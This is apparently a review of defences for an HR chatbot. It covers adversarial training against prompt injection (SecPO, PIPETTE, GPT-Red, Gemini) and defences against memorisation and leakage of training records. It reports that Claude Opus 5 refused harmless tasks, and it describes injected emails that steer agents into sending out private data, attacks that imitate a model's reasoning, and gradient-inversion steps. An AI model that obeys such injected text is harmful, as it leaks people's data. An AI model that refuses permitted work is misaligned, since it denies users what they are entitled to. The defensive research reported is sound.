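When the model's chance of sending the file has fallen to 10 per cent, DPO already gives it a good score, because DPO compares it with a model that sends the file nine times out of ten. SecPO compares it with a model that almost never sends the file, so it still gives a poor score and corrects the model more strongly than DPO does.

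For any single example, DPO and SecPO change the model's weights in the same direction. SecPO puts more emphasis on emails that would have changed the undefended model's behaviour. If an email would have had no effect, the two formulas give the same result. Training faster with DPO would not achieve this, because it would also increase the emphasis on emails that the model already handles safely.

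Real replies contain many tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller and the two formulas can differ much more. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reduced the log probability of unwanted replies to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

### SecPO's results

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed templates with stronger attacks. For each training example, one language model generated eight attacks, a second evaluated how well they worked on the current version of the model being trained, and the best one became the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, they trained the model on the strongest attack. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, then reused the saved attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

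The table compares three versions of the larger model. AgentDyn is a set of tasks in which an agent has to change its plans because of what it reads. DTaP-Bench contains fixed attacks in 12 kinds of work.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded within 800 tries per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
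| Thefts of private data through text in an image, within 1,600 tries | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed without attacks | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| DTaP-Bench tasks completed under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

The AgentDojo test used the same kind of adaptive search that had defeated earlier defences. Attackers succeeded against SecPO in seven of 80 cases. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 17 per cent, but even 17 per cent is far below Meta-SecAlign's rate. The result for images is surprising because the training attacks contained only text.

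Some DTaP-Bench cases involve theft of personal data. In one, the user asks which reviewers of a screen protector mention fingerprints, while three of the agent's tools return an instruction to email the user's contact details to a stranger. The Meta-SecAlign model sent the details, but the SecPO model just named the reviewers. Across the 123 cases with more than one injected instruction, attacks succeeded 41 times against Meta-SecAlign and four times against SecPO.

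Training on stronger attacks and using the new formula both made the models more resistant. In a separate test with up to 800 tries on instruction-following tasks, attackers succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen in 93.7 per cent of cases. Training on the stronger attacks with DPO reduced this to 60.9 per cent, and changing to the SecPO formula reduced it to 13.3 per cent. For Llama, the corresponding rates were 89.1, 29.2 and 12.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from training on the stronger attacks.

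SecPO had little effect on usefulness. Qwen's average score on six tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following was 88.9 per cent before training and 89.1 per cent after. However, such tests may miss damage to an agent's work. Meta-SecAlign left Llama 3.1 8B's average on the same six tests almost unchanged. But when He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a Meta-SecAlign version of the model for *PIPETTE*, it completed only 29.9 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 40.2 per cent for the undefended model. An employer should therefore test an HR chatbot on HR tasks.

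Models can also become less useful if they are too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test, completed 70.0 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to refusals of harmless tasks.

### Why the variety of attacks matters

PIPETTE (He and colleagues, November 2026) shows that training a model on attacks from the most successful red team available can backfire. The study compared two automated red-teamers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models that learn to write attacks through reinforcement learning. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39 per cent. PISmith also produced more training examples, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

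The researchers then used each set to train a copy of Qwen3-4B, again with reinforcement learning, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack worked in 47.5 per cent of cases against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5 per cent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks also produced the less robust model in two of three other comparisons, which varied the model and the training method. In the exception, the rates were close, at 12.5 per cent for PISmith and 15.0 per cent for RL-Hammer.

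He and colleagues think PISmith kept reusing a few tricks. Rewarding a red-teaming program for successful attacks gives it little incentive to look for a new method once it has found one that works. Both programs have features that encourage variety, but these mainly measure differences in wording, so changing a few words or adding irrelevant text can satisfy them. If thousands of training emails falsely claim that the user's request is already complete, the model may learn to ignore that claim but still follow an email that presents the theft as company procedure.

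PIPETTE's own red-teamer earns an extra reward for succeeding with a new strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A mathematical method then breaks these descriptions down into a small set of recurring strategies. For each new attack, a grader estimates how fully the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1. The extra reward is *S* × (1 − *E*), where *S* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the grader's score. The program regularly updates its set of strategies, so the red-teamer earns little extra for repeating a familiar one.

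Training Qwen3-4B with the same method on these more varied attacks lowered the highest success rate against it to 20.0 per cent. PIPETTE's red-teamer succeeded on 70.54 per cent of training tasks, more than PISmith, so the added variety did not make its attacks less successful.

The second half of PIPETTE changes how the model learns from the attacks. A standard reward gives one score for the whole task, so a model that sends out the salary file gets the same zero as one that ignores the attack but gives up before finishing the summary. PIPETTE trains the model to check for instructions in what it has just read, and then to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores each token by comparing the probability it would have if the model were told to ignore the attack with the probability it would have if the model were told to obey.

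The table shows how often an adaptive search succeeded against three models, with up to 248 tries per case. SecOPD, a related method, trains a model to act as it would without the attack.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | Other trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | Built-in training only | 10.0% |

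Without attacks, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8 per cent of its AgentDojo tasks after PIPETTE training, compared with 93.8 per cent before. During the adaptive search, the share fell from 97.5 to 90.0 per cent.

These results cannot show whether PIPETTE is better than SecPO, because SecPO was tested against a much stronger attacking model, which had up to 800 tries per task. PIPETTE's adaptive tests also used only 40 cases, so each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points. He and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that a lack of variety caused PISmith's poor results, because the sets of attacks also differed in other ways.

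Models also need to face attacks in varied settings. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create simulated workplaces with working tools and records. Its program finds places where an outsider could write text the agent will later read, such as a comment field or an email body. The agent's reward is its score for completing the user's task minus its score for carrying out the attacker's task, so an agent that refuses to do anything earns nothing.

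Training in 60 of these workplaces reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 14.23 to 7.17 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 29.16 to 18.34 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Both models also completed more of their users' tasks. Fine-tuning on successful work without attacks had barely changed the attack success rates, so the improvement in security seems to have come from training under attack. But ToolHazard uses six preset attack strategies and does not search for new ones, so it addresses only part of the problem that PIPETTE identified.

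### Google's training of Gemini

Google used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They first generated varied conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to invented private data. Automated attackers then wrote thousands of successful instructions to steal the data. To obtain good replies, the researchers added a warning about private information to the prompt and kept only the answers that ignored the attack and completed the user's request. They then trained Gemini to give such answers without the warning.

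In the tests, an attacker who did not know the user's passport number had to make Gemini send it out by email or through a calendar event. Training had included attacks that used the email tool, but none that used the calendar tool. A single attack text had to work across many conversations, as it would if a criminal emailed it to thousands of people.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
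|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, which also writes ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

*Share of test conversations in which the best attack text obtained the passport number.*

The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent. Training worked best against random-looking text and worst against ordinary language, which an applicant could easily put in an email. Training made almost no difference to TAP in the calendar test.

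Shi and colleagues reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say this result alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's security.

Adding a warning after the untrusted content reduced TAP's success in the calendar test from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. The same warning on Gemini 2.0 had reduced it to 10.8 per cent, so most of the protection came from the warning. However, telling a model never to reveal private information could stop legitimate sharing, such as sending salary information to the payroll office. Shi and colleagues consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. They also note that their tests used the same attack methods as the training, so protection against other methods is unknown.

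### OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has built a separate model to attack its products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described using reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The company introduced a much larger system, GPT-Red, in July 2026.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside the models it attacks. The attacker can change only what an outsider might control, such as one email or part of a web page. It tries an attack, usually sees how the other model responds, and revises the attack before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version works, and the defending model earns a reward for resisting it and completing its own task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

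In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of tricks, much as He and colleagues later found with PISmith. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. One of the resulting attacks used text that imitates a model's own reasoning, so that the model treats an outsider's instruction as its own conclusion.

In a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

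OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The figure it highlights is that only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on the new model. But in a direct injection, the attacker writes to the chatbot as a user. The more relevant tests for a malicious email are the indirect ones:

- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the Arena scenarios, less than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded.
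- None of the human attacks saved from the Arena worked.
- GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest tests, which included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and kinds of task left out of training. It resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks, although Wallace and colleagues say that errors in scoring can lower such figures.

Most of these tests used the same attacker that had supplied the training examples, so they may overestimate resistance to a different one. In an outside test, Chen and colleagues found that 20.8 per cent of DTaP-Bench's fixed attacks still worked on GPT-5.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained with the help of a precursor of GPT-Red.

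OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and was no more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training with images and with attacks spread over several messages.

### Costs and who can pay them

Only the largest developers can feasibly train models with GPT-Red's methods, because creating the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. SecPO needs far less computing power. Generating the attacks and training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end AI chips, and training Qwen3.6-27B on the saved attacks took seven hours on eight chips.

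Chen and colleagues have released their models and training attacks, so a company that builds its own HR chatbot can use them without repeating the search. A compressed version of the trained Qwen model runs on a single powerful desktop graphics card. A company that rents its model has to rely on the provider's training or choose another model.

Training also makes attacks more expensive. For Qwen3.6-27B, the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. This might deter someone who has to develop a separate attack for each victim, but $35 is little to spend on stealing a company's salary file.

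### Trust labels and untested attacks

SecPO assumes that the application can separate trusted text from untrusted text. This is easy when a tool fetches an email from a stranger, but harder when an HR officer copies a paragraph from that email into the request. If the application labels everything the officer enters as trusted, any hidden instructions in the paragraph reach the model as if the officer had written them. A message from a colleague's hacked account poses a similar problem if the application labels internal email as trusted.

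Some work also requires an agent to follow instructions in a document. An officer might ask the chatbot to complete the steps in an onboarding checklist, one of which is to send a new employee's bank details to payroll. The model can't do this if it ignores every instruction in the checklist, but following them all leaves it open to attack. Chen and colleagues consider getting a model to follow only the instructions that the user has authorised an unsolved problem.

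The attacks that still work against SecPO often present an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful DTaP-Bench attacks, the agent also completed what the user had asked for, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

Chen and colleagues expect future attackers to rely more on false information. For example, an email might falsely report a fault in the payroll system and lead the agent to conclude that it should send records to an outside "support" address. Removing or ignoring instructions would not help, because the email contains none. The same email could also deceive an employee.

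SecPO's main results also come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Training a reasoning model with SecOPD on SecPO's attacks, instead of SecOPD's original training set, cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 86.7 to 34.4 per cent, but this test also had reasoning switched off.

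## Adversarial training against memorising and revealing training records

Teaching an HR chatbot to ignore malicious emails does nothing about personnel records that it memorised during fine-tuning. Developers use a different kind of adversarial training for those. The name covers three techniques that share little except the idea of an opponent:

- Generator against discriminator: in a generative adversarial network (GAN), one model produces artificial images or records while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The aim is realism.
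- Model against privacy attacker: a model learns its task while an attacking model tries to work out which records it learned from. The aim is to leak less.
- Model against hostile inputs: a model practises on inputs designed to make it misbehave, such as subtly altered images or emails with hidden instructions. The aim is correct behaviour under attack.

Among forms of adversarial training, only training against a privacy attacker directly targets the leakage of records. A GAN could fool its discriminator perfectly by copying a real patient's scan, and training on hostile inputs can make leakage worse.

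### Adversarial regularisation

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, set up a game between a classifier, which sorts records into categories, and a membership inference attacker. Training looks for the classifier *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*L*(*f*) + λ × max *G*(*h*)

*G*(*h*) = ½ × (average of log *h* over *D*) + ½ × (average of log(1 − *h*) over *D′*)

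- *D* is the training set, and *L*(*f*) is the classifier's average prediction error on it.
- *h* is the attacking model. It sees a record, the record's correct category and the classifier's prediction, and gives a probability that the record was in *D*.
- *D′* is a reference set of similar records outside the training set.
- *G*(*h*) is the attacker's gain, which rises when *h* gives high probabilities to records in *D* and low ones to records in *D′*.
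- "Max" means that the classifier has to prepare for the most successful attacker.
- λ sets how much privacy counts relative to accuracy.

An attacker that gives 0.9 to every training record and 0.1 to every reference record has a gain of log 0.9, or about −0.11. One that always answers 0.5 has a gain of log 0.5, or about −0.69. Any attacker can always answer 0.5, so the defence cannot push the maximum gain below −0.69, where even the best attacker is only guessing.

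In practice, training alternates between the two models. The attacker trains for several steps on the classifier's current predictions, and the classifier then takes one step that reduces both its own error and the attacker's gain. An ordinary classifier often makes predictions with near certainty on its training records, which lets an attacker identify them. The defended classifier learns to make less confident predictions, so that they look much the same for training records and new ones.

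On a set of shopping records, the defence reduced the attacker's accuracy from 67.6 to 51.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The classifier's accuracy on new records fell from 80.1 to 76.5 per cent. The defence was less effective with fewer reference records. With 1,000 instead of 20,000, the attacker's accuracy was 59.2 per cent.

### What later attacks found

The mathematical argument for this defence assumes the strongest possible attacker, but the experiments used one particular neural network as the attacker. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tried simpler attacks. In one, the attacker judges a record to be a member of the training set if the classifier's confidence in the correct category exceeds a threshold set separately for each category.

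| Records | No defence, 2018 attack | Defence, 2018 attack | Defence, 2020 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 67.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Hospital discharges | 63.0% | 51.0% | 58.6% |

*Share of correct guesses about membership.*

Song and Mittal also found that the defence worked no better than early stopping, which ends training before the model fits individual records too closely. Early stopping is much simpler, since it needs no attacking model.

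Average accuracy can also hide serious harm to a few people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a "defence" that announces whether one person was in the training set and protects everyone else. It would pass the usual tests on a large data set. They re-examined five defences without a mathematical guarantee, adapting the attack to each one and measuring leakage only for planted records that resembled the most vulnerable real ones. They found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation did.

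Training on hostile inputs can add to the problem. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested image classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, membership attacks were right 57.43 per cent of the time against an ordinary classifier and up to 75.67 per cent against a robust one. That is about three and a half times as much leakage, measured as the improvement over guessing. All six robust training methods in the study increased the risk.

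Adversarial training makes an image classifier robust mainly on the pictures it trains on. One robust classifier still recognised 96 per cent of its training pictures after they were altered to fool it, but only 47 per cent of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a picture slightly and use the classifier's confidence to infer whether the picture was in its training data. These results do not show that training against prompt injection has the same effect on a language model, but they give a developer who puts real HR emails into such training a good reason to repeat the extraction audit afterwards.

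### Training language models to memorise less

A chatbot writes text rather than sorting records, so its adversarial training needs a different opponent. Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, trained small language models on emails and Reddit posts while a second model tried to identify each text's author from the first model's internal representation of it. The language model scored better when the second model's guesses were spread evenly over all the authors. Lowering the true author's probability would not have been enough, because an unusually low probability is also a clue.

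For invented phrases that each user repeated more than nine times, adversarial training reduced memorisation more than differential privacy did when the resulting models were similarly useful. For rarer phrases, the two methods were about equal. However, to make the models similarly useful, the researchers had to weaken differential privacy so much that it no longer guaranteed any privacy.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, replace the opponent with a comparison. They split the fine-tuning data into two halves at random and train a reference model on one half. They then train the model they intend to release on the other half, and penalise it wherever it predicts a token much better than the reference does. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct token and *r* is the reference's, the loss for that token is:

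−log *p* + *w* × max(0, log *p* − log *r* − *t*)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second applies only when the model's advantage exceeds a threshold *t*, and *w* sets its strength. Suppose a file contains an employee's phone number, and the reference gives the next digit a probability of 10 per cent while the model gives it 60 per cent. The advantage is log 6, or about 1.8, and the penalty applies. If both models give "leave" a probability of 90 per cent after "annual", there is no penalty, because that phrase is common to both halves. Nobody has to label the personal data in advance.

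The tests used student essays containing personal details, medical cases with invented patient identifiers and invented files on job applicants. TRAP reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness. Most standard techniques against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, hardly reduced memorisation.

The experiments also show why early stopping is not enough. Developers usually stop training when the model's average performance on unseen text no longer improves, but that average mostly reflects ordinary sentences. In one test, 20 of 2,000 applicant files each included a secret number that the model could learn only by memorising it. The model memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly while its overall results looked good. Smaller data sets and higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, also increased memorisation.

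TRAP has not been tested against an attacker who knows about the defence and trains similar models to calibrate the attack. Adversarial regularisation proved less protective in later tests than first reported, so TRAP's results are best treated as provisional.

### Reconstructing records from shared updates

Some organisations try to avoid pooling personal data by using federated learning, in which several parties train a model jointly. Each party, such as a hospital or subsidiary, trains on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting update. This update is often a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's weights that would reduce its error. But the gradient is calculated from the records, so a dishonest server may be able to reconstruct them from it.

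1. The attacker starts with a random image and calculates the gradient it would produce.
2. The attacker compares this with the gradient that the hospital sent.
3. A program adjusts the image to bring the two closer together and repeats the comparison many times.

An image generator such as a GAN makes the search easier. The attacker adjusts the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels, so every candidate looks like a plausible scan or face. This helps most when a defence has blurred the gradient, because the generator fills in the missing detail, though that detail may be wrong. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that reconstructed data can match a gradient and still be impossible in the setting it supposedly came from.

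*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) tested this kind of attack against three types of defence: adding noise to gradients, as in differential privacy, sending only part of each gradient, and disturbing the model's internal representation of the data. The attack still recovered detailed images under some settings of these defences. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested two strengths of noise, a cap on the size of the gradient, and noise and the cap together. The mild noise and the cap left recognisable reconstructions, while the strong noise noticeably degraded them.

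Researchers disagree about how often such attacks would work outside the laboratory. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) tried nine attacks, including generative ones, and found most of them ineffective when each party trained for several steps before sending its update. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) also found that ordinary multi-step training resists attacks that search for a matching gradient.

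Large batches alone are poor protection, because a newer attack can recover individual records even when the update averages over many of them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, solve for the records directly, without a generator. From a single update, an attacker who only watched the training recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128. The attack applies when parties send a gradient after every batch, so it does not contradict the findings on multi-step training.

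A further safeguard is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all the parties' updates. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that it and differential privacy would both limit the attacks it studied. But neither secure aggregation nor multi-step training stops the model from memorising training records, and anyone who can query the finished model can still try to extract them.

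### Sharing artificial medical images

A hospital can also share generated records in place of real ones. In *A deep learning approach to private data sharing of medical images* (2023), Sun, Plawinski and colleagues trained a GAN on 7,832 MRI images of spine sections from a clinical trial with 108 patients. They used it to create 10,000 artificial images, each labelled as neck, chest or lower back. A program trained to recognise these regions using only the artificial images did slightly worse on real patients than one trained on real images.

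To test privacy, the researchers took 1,000 real images, a third of which the GAN had trained on, and measured how close each was to its nearest artificial image. The distances did not reliably reveal which images had been in the training set. This supports releasing that set of artificial images, but the researchers assumed that outsiders would never get the generator. Access to it would allow more powerful attacks. The test also looked at overall patterns, so it could have missed a privacy leak affecting a patient with a very unusual spine.

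The discriminator provides no protection by itself, since it rewards resemblance to real scans. *Security and Privacy on Generative Data in AIGC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GANs generally memorise less than diffusion models, the type behind many popular image generators. A GAN's generator never sees the training images and learns only from the discriminator's feedback. But the survey cites evidence that copying by GANs increases sharply as data sets get smaller, and medical data sets are often small. A developer who wants a privacy guarantee can train the discriminator with differential privacy. The guarantee then covers the generated images too, because the generator learns about patients only through the discriminator.

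### Refusing to answer and learning to forget

Many chatbots decline to give out a private person's address because their developers trained them on examples of such refusals. A more refined version trains the model to consider the context of a request. For example, the developer pairs one salary record with two requests, one from the payroll office and one from a curious colleague, and rewards the model for answering the first and declining the second. Without the legitimate request, the model might learn never to discuss salaries. This training is most useful for personal data that the chatbot retrieves from documents, which may be proper to share with one user but not another. It works only if the application reliably identifies the user to the model.

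Refusal training changes what a model tends to say but does not remove memorised text from its weights. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, recall that attacks that push a chatbot out of its usual style of answering increased leakage by orders of magnitude, although researchers had expected safety training to reduce extraction. The high refusal rate that Reflection AI reports for Beam is therefore weak evidence of what an extraction attack would recover from it.

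Unlearning is meant to remove the memorised data itself from the model, for instance after a former employee asks for their records to be deleted. Retraining the model without those records is certain to work, but is usually too expensive for a large model. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training on other material so that the model keeps its general abilities.

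It is hard to tell whether adversarial training has removed a memorised record or only concealed it. In experiments that *Memorization Is Not Extraction* cites, text returned after light fine-tuning, so it had only become harder to elicit. Training too hard against memorisation can also reveal which records were used. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that a defended model can end up assigning its training records a lower likelihood than records it has never seen. An attacker who notices this can reverse the test and treat an unusually low likelihood for a phone number, for example, as a sign that the number was in the training data.

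Deleting data can also expose it. *DRAGD* (2025) presents an attack on federated unlearning that reconstructs data from differences between gradients. A server that keeps the updates from before and after a deletion can compare them to look for what changed. A convincing test of unlearning would compare the model with one that never saw the record, then fine-tune both briefly and attempt extraction again.

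### Differential privacy and its cost

All the defences so far rest on tests against known attacks. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Take two data sets, *A* and *B*, that differ in one person's record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*A*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*B*) in *S*] + δ

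This means that adding or removing one record can hardly change the probability of any outcome. The number ε limits this change, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack that wrongly flags 1 per cent of outsiders can correctly identify at most about 2.7 per cent of members. If ε is 8, the limit rises above 99.9 per cent, which is practically no limit.

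The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any that exceed a set size, and adds random noise before updating the weights, so no single record can have much influence. But if an employee's phone number occurs in ten records and the guarantee covers one record at a time, ε for that number is effectively ten times as large. The builder of an HR chatbot should therefore apply the limit to each person's records combined.

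The noise also hides useful patterns, especially rare ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that an ε of about 7 left their email model almost useless. Even with much weaker privacy, accuracy fell considerably more for the users with the fewest emails than for those with the most. Their model was small and trained from scratch. Aerni and colleagues note that starting from a model pre-trained on public data gives a better balance between privacy and usefulness. In Noor and colleagues' tests of differential privacy, the models that leaked nothing had started that way.

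Aerni et al. and Ustaomeroglu et al. reach opposite conclusions about whether differential privacy is worth the loss in performance. In Aerni's image tests, a carefully tuned DP-SGD with little noise leaked less than all five rival defences at similar accuracy, although its formal guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. In Ustaomeroglu's experiments, differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning before memorisation fell close to the level TRAP achieved. The two studies used different kinds of model and data, and Aerni's team used stronger attacks, adapted to each defence. Testing TRAP in a similar way might narrow its lead.

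### Provable protection for fine-tuned models

Segal and colleagues' method, SCP-Δr, offers a narrower guarantee but reduces accuracy less. It divides the fine-tuning records between two models. To choose each token, the application runs both models and combines their predictions so that a token is likely only if both models give it a high probability. If only one model trained on an employee's number, the other gives that number a low probability, so the application is unlikely to output it.

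The way two models' probabilities are combined affects how likely they are to reveal a memorised record. Suppose one model has memorised a ten-digit number and gives each correct digit a probability of 91 per cent, while the other gives every digit 10 per cent. Taking the lower probability for each digit and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent still leaves the correct digit at 53 per cent, because the first model gives the wrong digits very low probabilities. SCP-Δr first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which removes most of this distortion and leaves the correct digit at about 15 per cent. The chance of producing the whole number falls from 39 per cent with the first model alone to 0.16 per cent with the simple method and about one in 190 million with SCP-Δr.

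SCP-Δr also resets most token probabilities to their values before fine-tuning, keeping only the ten changes that matter most at each step. In a test with invented names and ten-digit identity numbers, attackers extracted 73 per cent of the full numbers from an unprotected model, 15 per cent with the simple method and less than 0.1 per cent with SCP-Δr. Accuracy in predicting new text did not fall.

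The guarantee limits how much more likely the protected system is to produce a token than a comparable system that never saw the record. It holds only if at least one of the two models did not train on the record or anything equivalent to it. A phone number in an email signature could easily end up in both halves of the training data, so an employer would have to keep all of a person's records in the same half, including other people's replies that quote them. The protection also disappears if someone steals the weights, because the thief can query each model separately.

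| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Only against an ideal attacker that training cannot fully reproduce | Many spare records; 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on the shopping data |
| TRAP | None | A second model during training; the released model learns from half the data |
| Refusal training | None, and the record stays in the weights | Some legitimate requests refused |
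| Approximate unlearning | Usually none | More training for each deletion; possible damage to other abilities |
| Differential privacy | Limits any attack on any record, but only meaningfully if ε is small | Lower accuracy, especially on rare cases; slower training |
| SCP-Δr | Limits extraction through the system's outputs if only one model saw the record | Two fine-tuned models and the original must run for every token |

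## Removing personal data from text before it is shared

When an HR officer pastes an employee's details into a chatbot, the provider receives them unless the company redacts the message first. Careful training of the model does not prevent this. Companies also redact documents before training a model on them, loading them into a document store or passing them to researchers.

### Detecting, changing and restoring details

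Suppose the officer writes this message about an invented employee:

> Joan Birtles (staff no. 48213) starts chemotherapy on 4 May. She is the only forklift trainer at our Hull depot. Her number is 07700 900482 and her email is joan.birtles@example.com. Please draft a letter explaining her sick pay.

A redaction program would handle it in five steps.

1. The program looks for direct identifiers, which here are the name, staff number, phone number and email address. A thorough program also looks for sensitive facts, such as the chemotherapy, and for indirect clues. Many people work in Hull and many people train forklift drivers, but only one person does both at this depot.
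2. It decides which details the chatbot needs. A letter about sick pay has to mention an absence but not a phone number. Models find this difficult. Shen et al. (2026), in *PII-Bench*, report that current models detect personal data adequately but struggle to judge which of it a question requires, especially when the text concerns several people.
3. It changes the other details. It can delete them, mask them with labels such as [PERSON_1], replace them with invented values, or generalise them, so that "4 May" becomes "this spring" and "our Hull depot" becomes "one of our sites".
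4. It sends the changed text to the chatbot.
5. It restores the real details if the reply needs them. A table on the company's own computers links [PERSON_1] to Joan Birtles, and the program uses it to put her name into the finished letter. This fails if the chatbot drops or alters the label. Generalised details are harder to restore, because nothing in the reply marks where they belong.

The first three steps should run on the company's own computers. If an outside service does the redacting, that service receives the full message.

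### Three methods applied to the message

Pattern rules look for text with a predictable form, such as an email address. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used free tool, combines such rules with a general-purpose model that recognises names. Trained detectors are small models that use the surrounding words to identify personal data. One is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which sorts personal data into eight types and can run on a laptop, according to de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. The third method has a language model rewrite the whole message.

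| Method | Possible result | What someone could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Joan Birtles (staff no. 48213) starts chemotherapy on 4 May. She is the only forklift trainer at our Hull depot. Her number is [PHONE] and her email is [EMAIL]. | Almost everything except how to contact her |
| Trained detector | [PERSON] (staff no. [ACCOUNT]) starts chemotherapy on [DATE]. She is the only forklift trainer at our Hull depot. Her number is [PHONE] and her email is [EMAIL]. | Her treatment, and her identity if they know the depot |
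| Rewriting by a language model | An employee is about to start a long course of medical treatment. | That someone at the company is ill |

*Illustrations of each method, not output from real tools. The request for a letter stays the same.*

The company could add a rule for five-digit staff numbers, but the rule would also flag five-digit order numbers. The trained detector leaves the job and the depot in the text because neither is one of Privacy Filter's eight types. Rewriting hides both, but it may also remove details the chatbot needs. For example, if the company has special sick-pay rules for cancer, "medical treatment" is too vague for the chatbot to write the right letter.

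### Accuracy by language and type of data

Recall is the share of the personal data in a text that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The F1 score combines them into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. The most sensitive types included health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

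| Detector | Method | F1, all data | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Pattern rules and name recognition | 0.20 | 7% |
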